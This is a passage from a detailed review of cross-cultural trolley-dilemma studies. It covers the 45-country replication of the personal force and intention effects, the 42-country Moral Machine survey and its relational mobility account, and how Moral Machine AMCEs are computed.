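| Familiar with such dilemmas | 43.0% | 46.9% | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| Failed the trolley attention check | 47.0% | 37.8% | 34.0% | 36.5% |
| Confused by the material | 19.4% | 12.3% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| Technical problem | 13.7% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Not a native speaker | 9.0% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Careless answers | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

The attention-check row combines the failures from both studies. Bago and colleagues report them separately, as 10.8% for Study 1 and 25.7% for Study 2. Both percentages are shares of all participants, but nobody took both checks, so each understates the failure rate among the people who took that check.

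Familiarity was the most common reason for exclusion. The survey ended by asking participants how familiar they were with dilemmas of this kind, and anyone who answered 4 or 5 out of 5 was excluded. The team had also preregistered a second analysis that kept these people. The paper reports a 36.2% exclusion rate for that analysis, but its trolley samples of 3,524 and 9,844 people imply that the other rules still removed about half of participants.

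The attention check was demanding. Participants had to choose the correct summary of their story from six, which are shown in Bago and colleagues' supplement. The summaries of the switch and loop cases both have Joe redirecting the trolley with a switch, and they differ mainly in whether the five would have survived with nobody on the side track, which is Thomson's test. Someone who followed the story but missed this point could easily choose the wrong summary and be excluded, so the check tends to keep people who noticed the feature that the experiment manipulates. The check also came after the judgment, and some versions of the story may be easier to recognize than others, so excluding people could leave groups that differ in more than the story they read.

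### Personal force lowered ratings in every cluster

The table gives the size of the personal force effect as Cohen's d, with Bayes factors in brackets. The team had registered a Bayes factor of 10 as the threshold for a successful replication.

| Cluster | Trolley, all exclusions | Trolley, familiar people kept | Speedboat, all exclusions | Speedboat, familiar people kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
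| Eastern | 0.38 (190) | 0.36 (92,000) | 0.59 (116,000) | 0.37 (24,000) |
| Southern | 0.51 (24 million) | 0.44 (5.9 trillion) | 0.37 (1,010) | 0.36 (7.8 million) |
| Western | 0.29 (80) | 0.30 (495,000) | 0.27 (25) | 0.35 (55 million) |

All twelve results passed the threshold, and the conclusion held when Bago and colleagues excluded no one. With all exclusions applied, using a pole instead of a trapdoor lowered the rating on the nine-point scale by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. Among only the people who already knew such dilemmas, five of six results passed, all but the Eastern speedboat comparison (d = 0.18, Bayes factor = 2).

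The Western cluster had the smallest d of the three, although it includes the United States, where the original d was 0.40. The team tested each cluster separately and did not test whether the clusters differed. Based on the published t values, the Southern and Western raw effects are about two standard errors apart with all exclusions, and somewhat less when participants familiar with the dilemmas are included. This difference is too small to conclude that personal force matters more in one cluster than in another. The effect sizes may also be slightly too high, because the team stopped collecting data for Study 1 once the evidence passed the threshold, which tends to produce overestimates. The original plan was to have 3,000 people after exclusions, but so many were excluded that reaching this number would have used up the participants needed for Study 2. The journal's editor agreed to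 the change.

Physical contact seems to add nothing, as in the 2009 study. Pushing by hand and pushing with a pole got similar ratings in all three clusters, with Bayes factors below 1. Bago and colleagues call this result inconclusive, which is true of the analysis with all exclusions. But when participants familiar with the dilemmas were kept in, the Bayes factors for the trolley dilemma were 0.09 in the Southern cluster and 0.08 in the Western cluster, both below the 1/10 threshold the team had set as evidence of no effect.

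### How much the effect of intention depended on the exclusions

The comparison between the switch and trapdoor cases also passed the threshold everywhere. Here the exclusions changed the effect size a great deal, as these values of d show.

| Cluster | Story | All exclusions | Familiar people kept | Nobody dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | Trolley | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Southern | Trolley | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
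| Western | Trolley | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Eastern | Speedboat | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Southern | Speedboat | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Western | Speedboat | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

For the trolley stories, including participants who were already familiar with the dilemmas hardly changed the effect size d, but including everyone cut it to between two fifths and two thirds of its value with all exclusions applied. The drop therefore comes from participants who failed the other exclusion rules, and they must have distinguished the two cases much less than the rest did. Some of them probably weren't reading carefully. Others may have read the story as most people read stories, without registering whether the death was necessary.

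Bago and colleagues conclude that the strict exclusions did not substantially alter their inferences and may have been unnecessary. This holds for whether the effect exists, but the exclusions did change its estimated size. In the Eastern cluster, d was 0.41 with the exclusions, a moderate effect by the usual convention, and 0.17 without them, which is below the threshold for a small effect. The higher figure is probably closer to how people respond when they have understood the story, and the lower one to how a sample of survey takers responds.

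The trolley comparison also changes more than intention. The trapdoor drops a man off a bridge, which Greene and colleagues suggested people may treat as an extra harm, whereas the switch turns a trolley that is already moving. The speedboat pair isolates intention much better. In both versions the driver accelerates and a passenger who can't swim falls out and drowns. In one, the boat can reach top speed only by losing the passenger's weight, and in the other the fall is a side effect of accelerating. People still rated the first version lower in every cluster. Intention therefore lowers ratings even without personal force. This is contrary to the 2009 experiment with the loop cases, but in line with the reanalysis of 19 stories and with Trolley Dilemma 2 in Many Labs 2.

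### The interaction

The replication also tested whether personal force lowers ratings more when the death is a means to an end. The table gives this interaction in points on the nine-point scale, with Bayes factors in brackets.

| Cluster | Trolley, all exclusions | Trolley, familiar people kept | Trolley, only familiar people | Speedboat, all exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | +0.11 (0.59) | −0.85 (2.9) | −2.00 (57) | −0.03 (0.43) |
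| Southern | −1.00 (9.35) | −1.39 (3.1 million) | −1.85 (690,000) | +0.11 (0.36) |
| Western | −1.23 (150 billion) | −1.17 (1.3 × 10³⁰) | −1.15 (5 × 10¹⁸) | −0.64 (222) |

In the Western cluster, the evidence for the interaction is strong in every analysis, and the interaction explains about 2% of the variance in trolley ratings (partial η² of .019), almost exactly as in 2009. In the main registered analysis, the Southern cluster just missed the threshold with a Bayes factor of 9.35. The Eastern cluster's Bayes factor was 0.59, which slightly favors no interaction but is far from strong evidence for that.

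Whether the Southern cluster's result counted as a replication depended on an arbitrary choice of scale. Bago and colleagues described the effects they expected if the interaction existed with a distribution that puts half its weight on effects below a given scale. They set the scale at 0.19, about two thirds of the original interaction's 0.28, and report that the same data would have counted as a replication with a scale of 0.21 or more. Elsewhere in their methods, they give the scale for this test as 0.37, which would also have made the result a replication. Because the result was so close to the threshold, it is best read as fairly good evidence for an interaction among Southern participants who judged the trolley story.

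Bago and colleagues describe the Southern cluster's results differently in their abstract and conclusion. In the abstract, they say the evidence was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters, depending on exclusion criteria. In the conclusion, they write that the interaction replicated in the Southern and Western clusters. The abstract fits the registered rule better, and the speedboat data support its caution, since the Southern interaction there was practically zero with all exclusions applied.

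The Eastern and Southern clusters had far too few people for this test. The registered plan required 1,800 people per condition in each cluster, or 7,200 per cluster and 21,600 in all, for a 95% chance of detecting the original interaction. The study finished with 323 in the Eastern cluster, 690 in the Southern and 2,971 in the Western. In their results, Bago and colleagues describe the target as 1,800 per cluster and write that the Western cluster reached it. The plan in their methods and supplement sets the target at 7,200 per cluster, so the Western cluster had 41% of the people it needed and the Eastern cluster had less than 5%.

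Small samples don't fully explain the Eastern result. The published 89% interval for its interaction runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.8 points, which excludes the Western figure of −1.23. Taken alone, that suggests the interaction was weaker than in the West among Eastern participants who didn't know the dilemma. But among those who did, it was −2.00, larger than the Western one. The Bayes factor also passed 10 when the team included all Eastern participants, so the description of the Eastern evidence as inconclusive in all analyses applies to the registered main tests but not to these two analyses.

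The team had predicted that including participants already familiar with the dilemmas would shrink the effects, but in the Eastern and Southern clusters it made the interaction larger. In Many Labs 2, familiarity was associated with a smaller gap between the switch and footbridge cases. Bago and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't separate. Familiar participants may differ in some other way, such as education, or knowing the problem may change how people reason or feel about it. A student taught in a lecture that pushing and diverting are supposed to differ might then judge them differently, which would also make the interaction larger.

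In every cluster, the speedboat interaction was either smaller than the trolley interaction or absent. The team suspects weaker emotional engagement, the fixed order, or confusion, since the stories were originally for Americans and more people outside the West found the material confusing. The wording may also contribute. In both speedboat stories that involve personal force, the driver pushes a large container that knocks the passenger overboard. The stories differ only in whether he needs to lose the passenger's weight or the container's, a much subtler contrast than pushing a man off a bridge versus bumping into him.

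### Later work on force and intention

The strongest challenge to personal force as an explanation comes from stories in which people accept an act that uses force or reject one that doesn't. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed several in 2017. In one, a passenger getting off a bus can shove a large man onto a suicide bomber, killing both but saving five people on board. Railton's respondents treated this more like the switch case than the footbridge case, despite the push. Two other stories involve no force. In one, a bystander waves at five workers to get them off the track, which leads a sixth man to step into the trolley's path. In the other, the bystander beckons a large man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley. Respondents approved of waving but not of beckoning. Railton argued that people ask what kind of person would do such a thing, and 79% of his respondents said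 they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, compared with 78% for the footbridge push.

McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, found in a pilot study that a confound had probably influenced Railton's results. They then repeated his study as a Registered Report, with larger, more diverse samples and better-controlled stories, and found that both personal force and the difference between means and side effect influenced judgments. The beckoning and waving stories already suggest this, because the beckoned man's body saves the five, while the sixth man's death does not. McHugh and colleagues also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Feltz and May, which found that the difference between means and side effect had a small overall effect that varied with personal force. The 45-country study found the same kind of interaction in the West.

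The comparison between the pole and the trapdoor still holds, since the two stories are otherwise nearly identical. People find a given sacrifice less acceptable when it requires personal force, but they find some sacrifices that require it more acceptable than others that don't.

### The collectivism hypothesis

Bago and colleagues also predicted that personal force and intention would matter more in collectivist countries, where people reportedly feel guilt and shame more often and more intensely. They tested whether the interaction between personal force and intention grew with a country's collectivism score. With all exclusions applied, the Bayes factors were 1.2 for the trolley stories and 0.9 for the speedboat stories. When participants familiar with the dilemmas were kept, they were 2.2 and 0.7. Four questionnaire measures of participants' own individualism and collectivism were also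 inconclusive. None of the Bayes factors came near 1/10, so the data do not show that collectivism is irrelevant.

Without exclusions, two results became stronger, both in the predicted direction. The Bayes factor was 5.1 for country-level collectivism in the speedboat stories and 9.8 for people who value cooperation among equals in the trolley stories. The team calls these results moderate evidence in the results section and "strong evidence" in the discussion, but neither Bayes factor reached 10, and the team had not preregistered the analysis.

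The country score is a poor measure of collectivism. It is a country's distance from the United States on the collectivism items of the cultural distance index, the same family of measures that critics applied to Many Labs 2. In the supplement, Bago and colleagues list China and the United Kingdom at the same value, 0.075, and Brazil at 0.097. Eight countries, including Denmark and Portugal, have no score. Failing to find a relationship with this measure is therefore weak evidence that collectivist cultures respond no differently to personal force. Bago and colleagues suggest that future work examine other traits, such as social mobility, for which they cite the 42-country survey by Awad and colleagues.

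### What "universal" covers

Bago and colleagues call the personal force effect culturally universal, but limit this claim to the cultures they tested. They did not try to reach small-scale societies such as hunter-gatherers. Their participants were mostly young, educated and online, and they acknowledge that the sample is still educated, industrialized and possibly rich, even where it isn't Western. They also note that the pandemic may have affected answers, for example through moral fatigue. They collected all their data during the pandemic, from April 2020 to January 2021 (Bago, 2022, *Reporting Summary*).

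The evidence is also limited to three clusters of countries and does not establish the effect in each of the 45. After exclusions, the Eastern result for personal force rests on 381 people from ten countries, or about 19 per version per country, so the study could not have detected the absence of an effect in any one of them. The team did not estimate how much the personal force effect varied between countries, whereas Klein and colleagues did for their samples, so there is no I-squared or tau to compare. The data do support an average effect in the same direction and of roughly similar size in each cluster, which is still a substantial result for a cultural comparison of a subtle effect.

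### Ratings by country

The study provides little information on baseline rates because its registered tests all concerned effects. Participants gave both yes-or-no answers and nine-point ratings, but the team analyzed only the ratings, as registered, and the article gives no acceptance percentages. In the supplement, Bago and colleagues plot each country's average rating against its collectivism score but do not list the values. Most averages lie between about 3 and 5, on the disapproving side of the scale or at its midpoint.

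Those averages are hard to compare because they pool all the cases a country's participants read, and the mix of cases differs between countries. In the final trolley data, Study 2 accounts for 84% of the Western participants but only 46% of the Eastern ones. Study 2 contains the switch case, which people find much easier to accept than dropping a man off a bridge, so the Western averages would be higher even if everyone held the same views. The samples also differ in age and sex. The Japanese sample had a mean age of 44 and was 64% male, while the Malaysian sample had a mean age of about 20 and was 17% male. Bago states that the convenience sample is "not representative of a country's population."

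The supplement gives cluster averages for one related measure, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that all participants filled in. It measures acceptance of harming some people to help more and the belief that we owe as much to strangers as to those close to us, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Average scores for the first attitude were nearly identical across clusters, at 3.40 in the Eastern, 3.34 in the Southern and 3.50 in the Western. For the second, they ranged from 3.70 in the Eastern to 4.22 in the Southern. Bago and colleagues report that dilemma ratings correlated with the first attitude at 0.40 to 0.45 and with the second at only 0.05 to 0.20.

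Country-level collectivism did not predict how acceptable people found the sacrifices overall, contrary to the team's expectation. More competitive people, who agreed with statements such as "Winning is everything", found the sacrifices more acceptable, with Bayes factors in the billions or more for both kinds of story. This is a difference between individuals, and the samples were not chosen to represent their countries.

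The raw data are public and include the yes-or-no answers, so a researcher can compute acceptance rates for a single case in a single country. The rates would be usable to describe the participants in the larger samples, such as the 3,611 Americans, 2,887 Germans and 1,677 Chinese who finished the survey. They would mean very little for Lebanon, with 20 people, or Ecuador, with 45.

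## The 42-country survey of three trolley cases

Awad and colleagues asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about the switch, loop and footbridge cases. Unlike Bago and colleagues, they reported how many people in each country accepted the sacrifice in each case. Their survey is the most direct evidence that baseline rates of acceptance differ between countries.

### How the survey worked

The survey ran on the website of the Moral Machine, a popular online experiment about self-driving cars, so its participants had found the site themselves. In June 2017 the team added a "Classic" mode with only the three trolley cases, and the article covers answers up to March 2019. Each visitor judged all three cases in random order. For each case, visitors saw the question "What should the man in blue do?" with a short text and two pictures side by side, one of him doing nothing and one of him acting, and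 picked one of the pictures. They did not rate the act or say whether it was permissible.

In the stories, an empty boxcar rolls towards five people, fast enough to kill anyone it hits. The footbridge text specifies that the large person is heavy enough to slow the boxcar and that the man in blue is not, so he can't jump instead. The loop text says that the boxcar will hit the one person on the side track "and grind to a halt", and so will not loop round to the five, but readers have to infer that it would not have stopped on an empty track.

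The team kept only visitors who answered all three cases, and only countries with at least 200 of them. They identified each visitor's country by IP address, so a Chinese student in Boston would be counted under the United States. Of the 42 countries that qualified, 24 are in Europe, ten in Asia, six in the Americas, two in Oceania and none in Africa.

The stories were available in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. In at least 14 of the countries, including Italy, Poland, Turkey and Vietnam, the main language is not on that list, so most visitors must have read the stories in a foreign language. This could raise their acceptance rates, because Costa and colleagues found in 2014 that people accept sacrifices more readily in a second language. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), a University College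 London study, translated its stories for its Chinese participants for this reason.

About 20,000 visitors also filled in an optional survey. They were mostly young, male and college-educated. They were also left-leaning (37 on a scale from 0 for progressive to 100 for conservative) and not very religious (25 out of 100).

### The same order in 42 countries

The country averages were 81% for the switch case, 72% for the loop case and 51% for the footbridge case, and this order held in all 42 countries.

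The difference between switch and loop is the harder one to establish because it is small. In a country with only 200 visitors, chance typically shifts the measured difference by 3 or 4 points. If the true difference were 9 points everywhere, a reversal would be rare even in the smallest samples. A country with no true difference would have about an even chance of showing a reversal. Finding no reversals in 42 countries is therefore good evidence that few of them, if any, lack the difference.

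Awad and colleagues also examined the Many Labs 2 data for 19 countries. People accepted the switch sacrifice more often than the loop sacrifice in 17 of them, and the difference was significant in 11. The other two countries, which had the smallest samples (a median of 39 people per case), showed a nonsignificant difference in the opposite direction.

The footbridge figure of 51% is much higher than the 17% in Many Labs 2 and the 11% in Hauser and colleagues' study. Awad and colleagues cite Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman, who found that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over the decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. They add that the makeup of their sample could also explain the difference. The generational explanation doesn't fit Many Labs 2 well, since its participants had a mean age of 22 or 23 and many must have been born around 1990 or later.

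The difference in the question may not explain it either. The London team reviews several studies in which more people said they would act than called the act acceptable. In a 2015 study by Gold and colleagues, 85% said they would act and 65% called it acceptable. But those people were saying what they would do themselves. When Gold and colleagues asked whether someone else should act, which is closer to the question about the man in blue, the share in favor was no higher than the share who called the act permissible. The remaining possible explanations are the young male sample, the two-picture format, and the fact that everyone judged all three cases. Someone who has just diverted the boxcar may feel bound to push the man too, which would shrink the gap between the cases.

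### How far apart the countries are

Awad and colleagues show the country percentages in a chart but don't quote any in the article's text. A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where team member Iyad Rahwan directs a research center, gives a few of them. Because every country ranked the cases in the same order, these figures also set limits on the rates the release leaves out.

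| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 42 countries | 81% | 72% | 51% |
| Germany | 82% | between 49% and 82% | 49% |
| China | 58% | between 32% and 58% | 32% |
| Vietnam | above 66% | above 66% | 66% |

Participants in Vietnam were more likely to accept pushing a man off a bridge than participants in China were to accept diverting the boxcar, although both groups ranked the three cases in the same order. Acceptance rates in Germany and China differ by 24 points on the switch case and 17 points on the footbridge case. Each country's sample had at least 200 people, which gives its rate a margin of error of at most about 7 points, so chance can't account for differences this large.

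According to the press release, most Western countries had rates close to Germany's on the switch case, and only some East Asian countries had noticeably lower ones. Rates for the footbridge case varied more between countries.

The chart ranks the countries within each continent by their average acceptance of the three sacrifices. The United States is first in the Americas and Colombia is last. Czechia is first in Europe and Belarus is last. In Asia, Vietnam is first, followed by Israel, Turkey and India, while Japan, Taiwan and China are the last three.

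Awad and colleagues group countries by continent and give no averages for the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters that Bago and colleagues used. An average for Asia would be uninformative because it would combine Vietnam's 66% for the footbridge with China's 32%. Awad and colleagues also warn against the common practice of comparing the United States with China or Japan and calling the result an East-West difference. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the regions because the United States is one of the most accepting Western countries, while China and Japan are among the least accepting Eastern ones.

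The Chinese figures have some outside support. Ahlenius and Tännsjö, who surveyed random samples in 2012, found that 52% of Chinese and 81% of American participants would act in the switch case, and 22% and 39% would in the footbridge case. Vietnam's figure is less certain. Vietnamese was not one of the survey's ten languages, so the Vietnamese participants were people willing and able to take a moral survey in a foreign language. They may differ from other Vietnamese people more than the German participants, who could read the stories in German, differ from other Germans.

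### The loop case

The average acceptance rate for the sacrifice in the loop case was 72%. In China, the rate among these participants cannot have been above 58%, and it was about 49% if the Chinese gap between switch and loop matched the 9-point average. The 72% figure therefore describes a typical country in the survey, but using it as the human answer would be at least 14 points too high for China.

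The gap between the loop and switch cases may vary less between countries than the rates themselves. Awad and colleagues examined this with funnel plots, which place each country by its sample size and the difference between two cases. If countries differ only by chance, the points spread out where samples are small and converge where they are large. The points converged for the difference between switch and loop, and the team concluded that this difference might be fairly uniform across the world. For the difference between loop and footbridge, countries with larger samples were more spread out than those with smaller ones, which the team took as a sign of strong cultural influence on the footbridge case. They based both conclusions on the shape of the plots and reported no tau for either difference in the article.

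The size of the switch–loop difference is also less clear than it looks. Awad and colleagues put it at about 0.10 in Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions p and q:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p) − 2 × arcsin(√q)

With the average rates of 81% and 72%, the formula gives 0.21, twice the published figure. The team may have left out the factor of 2, which would give 0.11. Alternatively, the difference may be smaller in the countries with the most visitors, where an h of 0.10 would mean something like 81% against 77%. Countries with fewer visitors would then need larger gaps to bring the average up to 9 points. The data are public, so anyone who wants to rely on the number can recompute it.

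The average rates also don't show how individuals combined their answers. Someone who applied the principle of double effect strictly, using Thomson's test, would accept the switch sacrifice and refuse the loop one. At most 28% of participants can have answered this way, since 72% accepted the loop sacrifice. At least 9% must have, since acceptance was 9 percentage points higher for the switch sacrifice. Most participants therefore did not follow the principle strictly, at least as Thomson's test applies it, though it may still have influenced people's answers. Many people find it hard to decide whether the death in the loop case is intended or only foreseen, and a text that says the boxcar will "grind to a halt" does not make it much easier.

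### Relational mobility

Awad and colleagues explain the differences between countries mainly by relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Where it is low, people have few chances to replace their friends and colleagues and tend to keep them for life.

Researchers measure relational mobility with a 12-item questionnaire. According to *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, respondents think of the people around them, for example at work or in the neighborhood, and say how far they agree with statements such as "They have many chances to get to know other people." The country scores come from an online survey of 16,939 people in 39 countries between 2014 and 2016, described in *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* (Claessens and Kyritsis, 2022). The scores therefore reflect what people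 believe about those around them. According to *Does relational mobility vary across national regions?*, nobody had yet tried to measure relational mobility objectively, from archives or observation.

Awad and colleagues had relational mobility scores for 23 of their 42 countries. The table shows the correlation, with 95% confidence intervals, between a country's score and the share of its participants who accepted each sacrifice.

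| Case | All 23 countries | Asian countries only |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.67 (0.36 to 0.85) | 0.95 (0.59 to 0.99) |
| Loop | 0.56 (0.20 to 0.79) | 0.83 (0.05 to 0.98) |
| Footbridge | 0.64 (0.32 to 0.83) | 0.93 (0.50 to 0.99) |

Participants in countries with lower relational mobility rejected the sacrifices more often. The correlations remained when the team controlled for individualism, gross domestic product and religiosity.

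The proposed mechanism is reputation. In several experiments, participants had less trust in people who endorsed sacrifices and were less likely to choose them as partners. Railton's respondents similarly said they would trust a roommate less for pushing the man. Losing friends' trust does more harm to someone who can't easily find new friends, so people in low-mobility societies would have a stronger reason to avoid the unpopular view. Refusing the sacrifice would signal that they can be trusted.

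Visitors to a website had little reason to worry about what their friends would think of their answers, so the reputation theory works only if social pressure changes what people believe as well as what they say in public. Awad and colleagues suggest that it might, by making some ideas morally "unthinkable". They also point out that one could predict the opposite correlation, because people who can choose their friends freely have to compete to be chosen and might be more careful to seem trustworthy. The data went against that prediction, but the reputation theory could have explained either result, so the correlation is weaker evidence for it than for a theory that could predict only the observed result.

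### How strong the correlation is

The sample of 23 countries is small, and the confidence interval for the loop case runs from a weak correlation to a very strong one. Most of the information comes from Asia, but the published p-values imply that only six of the countries are Asian. The other 17 all have high relational mobility and high acceptance. China and Vietnam, the two ends of the Asian range, are probably missing, since neither is among the 27 countries that Claessens and Kyritsis could match with a relational mobility score in their first study.

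The countries are also related to one another, since neighbors often share languages, religions and institutions. Suppose some trait common to East Asian societies, unrelated to friendship, makes people reluctant to intervene. Each of these countries would then have both low relational mobility and low acceptance of intervening. An ordinary correlation would count each country as separate evidence for a link between the two, although together they are closer to a single observation.

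The two sets of data also came from different people. One group had filled in a questionnaire about their social lives, and the other had visited a website about self-driving cars. If the kind of person who visits such a site differs from country to country, some of the variation in acceptance reflects that difference, which could strengthen or weaken the correlation. Rahwan said in the press release that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

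Claessens, Kyritsis and Quentin Atkinson reanalyzed the data in 2020 with a different statistical model that also included countries with fewer than 200 visitors. Relational mobility no longer predicted acceptance in the switch and loop cases, but it predicted acceptance in the footbridge case more strongly than before.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to Claessens et al*, accepted that this could be right. All the experiments they knew of that found reputational damage from endorsing a sacrifice had used the footbridge case or a similar one, such as smothering a crying baby to avoid detection by enemy soldiers. Two studies that used only the switch case had found no such damage. If only the footbridge sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, relational mobility should matter only in that case. Something else would then have to explain why countries differ on the other two cases,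 and the team could not say what. They also noted that the two switch studies had only North American participants, and that people in Asia might see the switch case differently.

### The switch case in China and Japan

The studies that compare Chinese and Western participants suggest that the two groups differ more on the switch case than on the footbridge case. In the press release, approval is lower in China than in Germany on both cases, and the gap is larger on the switch case. In Ahlenius and Tännsjö's survey, approval in China is 29 points lower than in the United States on the switch case and 17 points lower on the footbridge case. A theory in which reputation matters only for the footbridge case would leave the larger gap unexplained in both comparisons.

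The London team found the same pattern with 94 English and 94 Chinese participants. They asked how many people out of 100 would consider the act morally acceptable, and then how likely participants were to do it themselves. The Chinese answers were lower on the switch case (d = 0.31), but the two groups hardly differed on the footbridge case (d = 0.07). Chinese participants expected about as much approval from others as English participants did, but were less willing to act. The team suggests that the Chinese participants gave more weight to the people who would disapprove.

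That is close to Awad and colleagues' idea, but the study did not measure relational mobility, and its evidence is fairly weak. The Chinese participants were 13 years younger on average, a larger share of them were women, and about half were recruited through acquaintances of other participants. The interaction between culture and type of dilemma was significant (p = .018), but the follow-up tests for each dilemma have about 750 degrees of freedom from 188 people. They seem to treat several answers from one person as independent, which would make their p-values too small.

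Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, studied why people in Japan, a country with low relational mobility, refuse to pull the lever. They gave 119 female students the switch case three times. The share who would pull the lever was 52.9% when they had five seconds to answer, 43.7% when they could take their time, and 37.0% after small-group discussion. Students who agreed with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person" were less likely to pull it. Agreement with statements about rights and dignity did not consistently predict their answers, so students seem to have refused more to avoid responsibility than to follow a moral rule against using people. Hashimoto and colleagues also cite evidence that Japanese people expect less credit than Americans for pulling the lever.

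This fits the suspicion that even the switch case carries a social risk in East Asia. But more than half of the drop happened before anyone discussed the problem, and no comparison group answered three times without a discussion. All the participants were Japanese, so the experiment can't show whether Americans would have reacted differently.

### A broader test

Claessens and Kyritsis tested a wider version of the idea in 2022. If the ease of changing partners shapes moral behavior, it should also predict other attitudes that affect how a person looks to potential partners, such as generosity and disapproval of cheating. They expected people in high-mobility societies to be more cooperative, because people there could leave bad partners and would have to compete for good ones. Awad and colleagues had mentioned this reasoning as the alternative to their own. Claessens and Kyritsis preregistered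 the prediction and tested it with surveys of 27,125 people in 27 countries and 54,728 in 32 countries.

Their method addresses several problems with the trolley correlation. They controlled for how harsh a country's environment is and how its people traditionally farmed, because each may affect both relational mobility and moral attitudes. They allowed for similarity between countries that are close geographically or linguistically, so that neighbors no longer counted as fully separate observations. They also took into account that the relational mobility scores are estimates.

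After these controls, relational mobility was positively related only to altruism and to trust in people of another religion, not to reciprocity, general trust, collective action or judgments of cheating. In the first survey, adding the controls changed the relationship with general trust from roughly zero to clearly negative, which shows how much a correlation between countries can depend on the choice of model.

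Neither survey included a trolley case, so the result does not directly test Awad and colleagues' explanation. More than half of the countries in the first survey were in Western Europe and North America, where relational mobility is uniformly high, which makes any link to moral attitudes harder to detect. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that relational mobility broadly influences moral attitudes, and the most careful analysis of the trolley data supports a link only for the footbridge case.

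## The Moral Machine experiment

The 42-country survey was a small addition to the Moral Machine website. The main experiment asked which people a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

The Moral Machine experiment varies who dies and keeps the manner of death nearly constant, whereas the trolley studies vary how people die and include almost no information about the victims. Bago and colleagues used the experiment's Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, so how the Moral Machine team built them also matters for the 45-country results.

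### The task

In each scenario, the brakes of a self-driving car suddenly fail. The visitor sees two pictures, one in which the car stays on course and kills one group, and one in which it swerves and kills another. The question is "What should the self-driving car do?", and the visitor clicks on the preferred outcome. Each group has one to five characters from a set of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A text description appears only if the visitor asks for it.

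A session has 13 scenarios. One is completely random, and the other twelve test six attributes, with two scenarios for each: species (humans against pets), number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status. In the age scenarios, the software pairs every younger character with an older one of the same sex, so the groups are the same size. In the number scenarios, a group faces a copy of itself with one to four extra characters, which can be any of the 20 characters, including the dog.

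Each scenario also randomly varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing on a green or red signal. Together these options allow about 26 million scenarios, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

In the Moral Machine's dilemmas, killing one group is never the means of saving the other. They pass Thomson's test, since the other group would still survive if the people the car kills had vanished beforehand. Nobody pushes anyone, either. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effects of intention or personal force, and its results can't confirm or contradict the effects that Many Labs 2 and Bago and colleagues measured.

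### The average marginal component effect

Because each scenario mixes several attributes, the team separated their effects using the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that people spare a group when one attribute of the group changes, averaged over all the other attributes.

In an invented example, people make 200 decisions about a younger and an older group. Staying on course kills the younger group in half of the scenarios and the older group in the other half.

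| Scenario | Decisions | Spare the young | Spare the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on course kills the young | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Staying on course kills the old | 100 | 80 | 20 |

People spare the young in 150 of 200 decisions (0.75) and the old in 50 (0.25), so the AMCE for age is the difference, 0.50. The same decisions also give an AMCE for staying on course. People stay on course in 110 of the 200 decisions (0.55), saving the old in the 30 at the top right and the young in the 80 at the bottom left. They swerve in the other 90 (0.45), so this AMCE is 0.10. Because the group straight ahead is chosen at random, neither attribute distorts the estimate for the other.

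In the real experiment, some combinations were more common than others, so the team reweighted the answers. They also had to restrict some comparisons. A passenger can't jaywalk, for example, so they estimated the preference for law-abiding pedestrians only from scenarios with pedestrians on both sides.

When the two versions of an attribute always face each other, the AMCE has a simple relation to the share p of decisions that spare the preferred group:

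AMCE = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The observed AMCE for age was 0.49. This is the difference between the probabilities of sparing the younger and older groups, so people spared the younger group in about 74.5% of decisions, not about half.

The AMCE also depends on which groups are paired. The team later added some scenarios that set similar groups against each other, such as young against young, and left them out of the main results. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues note that including these scenarios with equal weight would halve five of the AMCEs. When two young groups face each other, people spare each one half of the time on average, whatever their preference about age. Averaging 0.745 with 0.5 gives about 0.62 for the young and leaves 0.38 for the old, so the AMCE falls to about 0.25 even though preferences are unchanged. An AMCE from another sample, or from a language model, is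 comparable with the published ones only if the groups are paired in the same way.

### The nine preferences

The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for sparing law-abiding pedestrians and people of higher status were moderate, and those for sparing fit people, women, and pedestrians over passengers were weaker. The weakest preference, at 0.06, was for staying on course.

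The supplement plots the raw AMCEs of 130 countries, and the axes show their approximate range across countries. The last column converts each range to shares of decisions using the formula above.

| Preference | AMCE in different countries, roughly | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
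| Crossing legally over jaywalking | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
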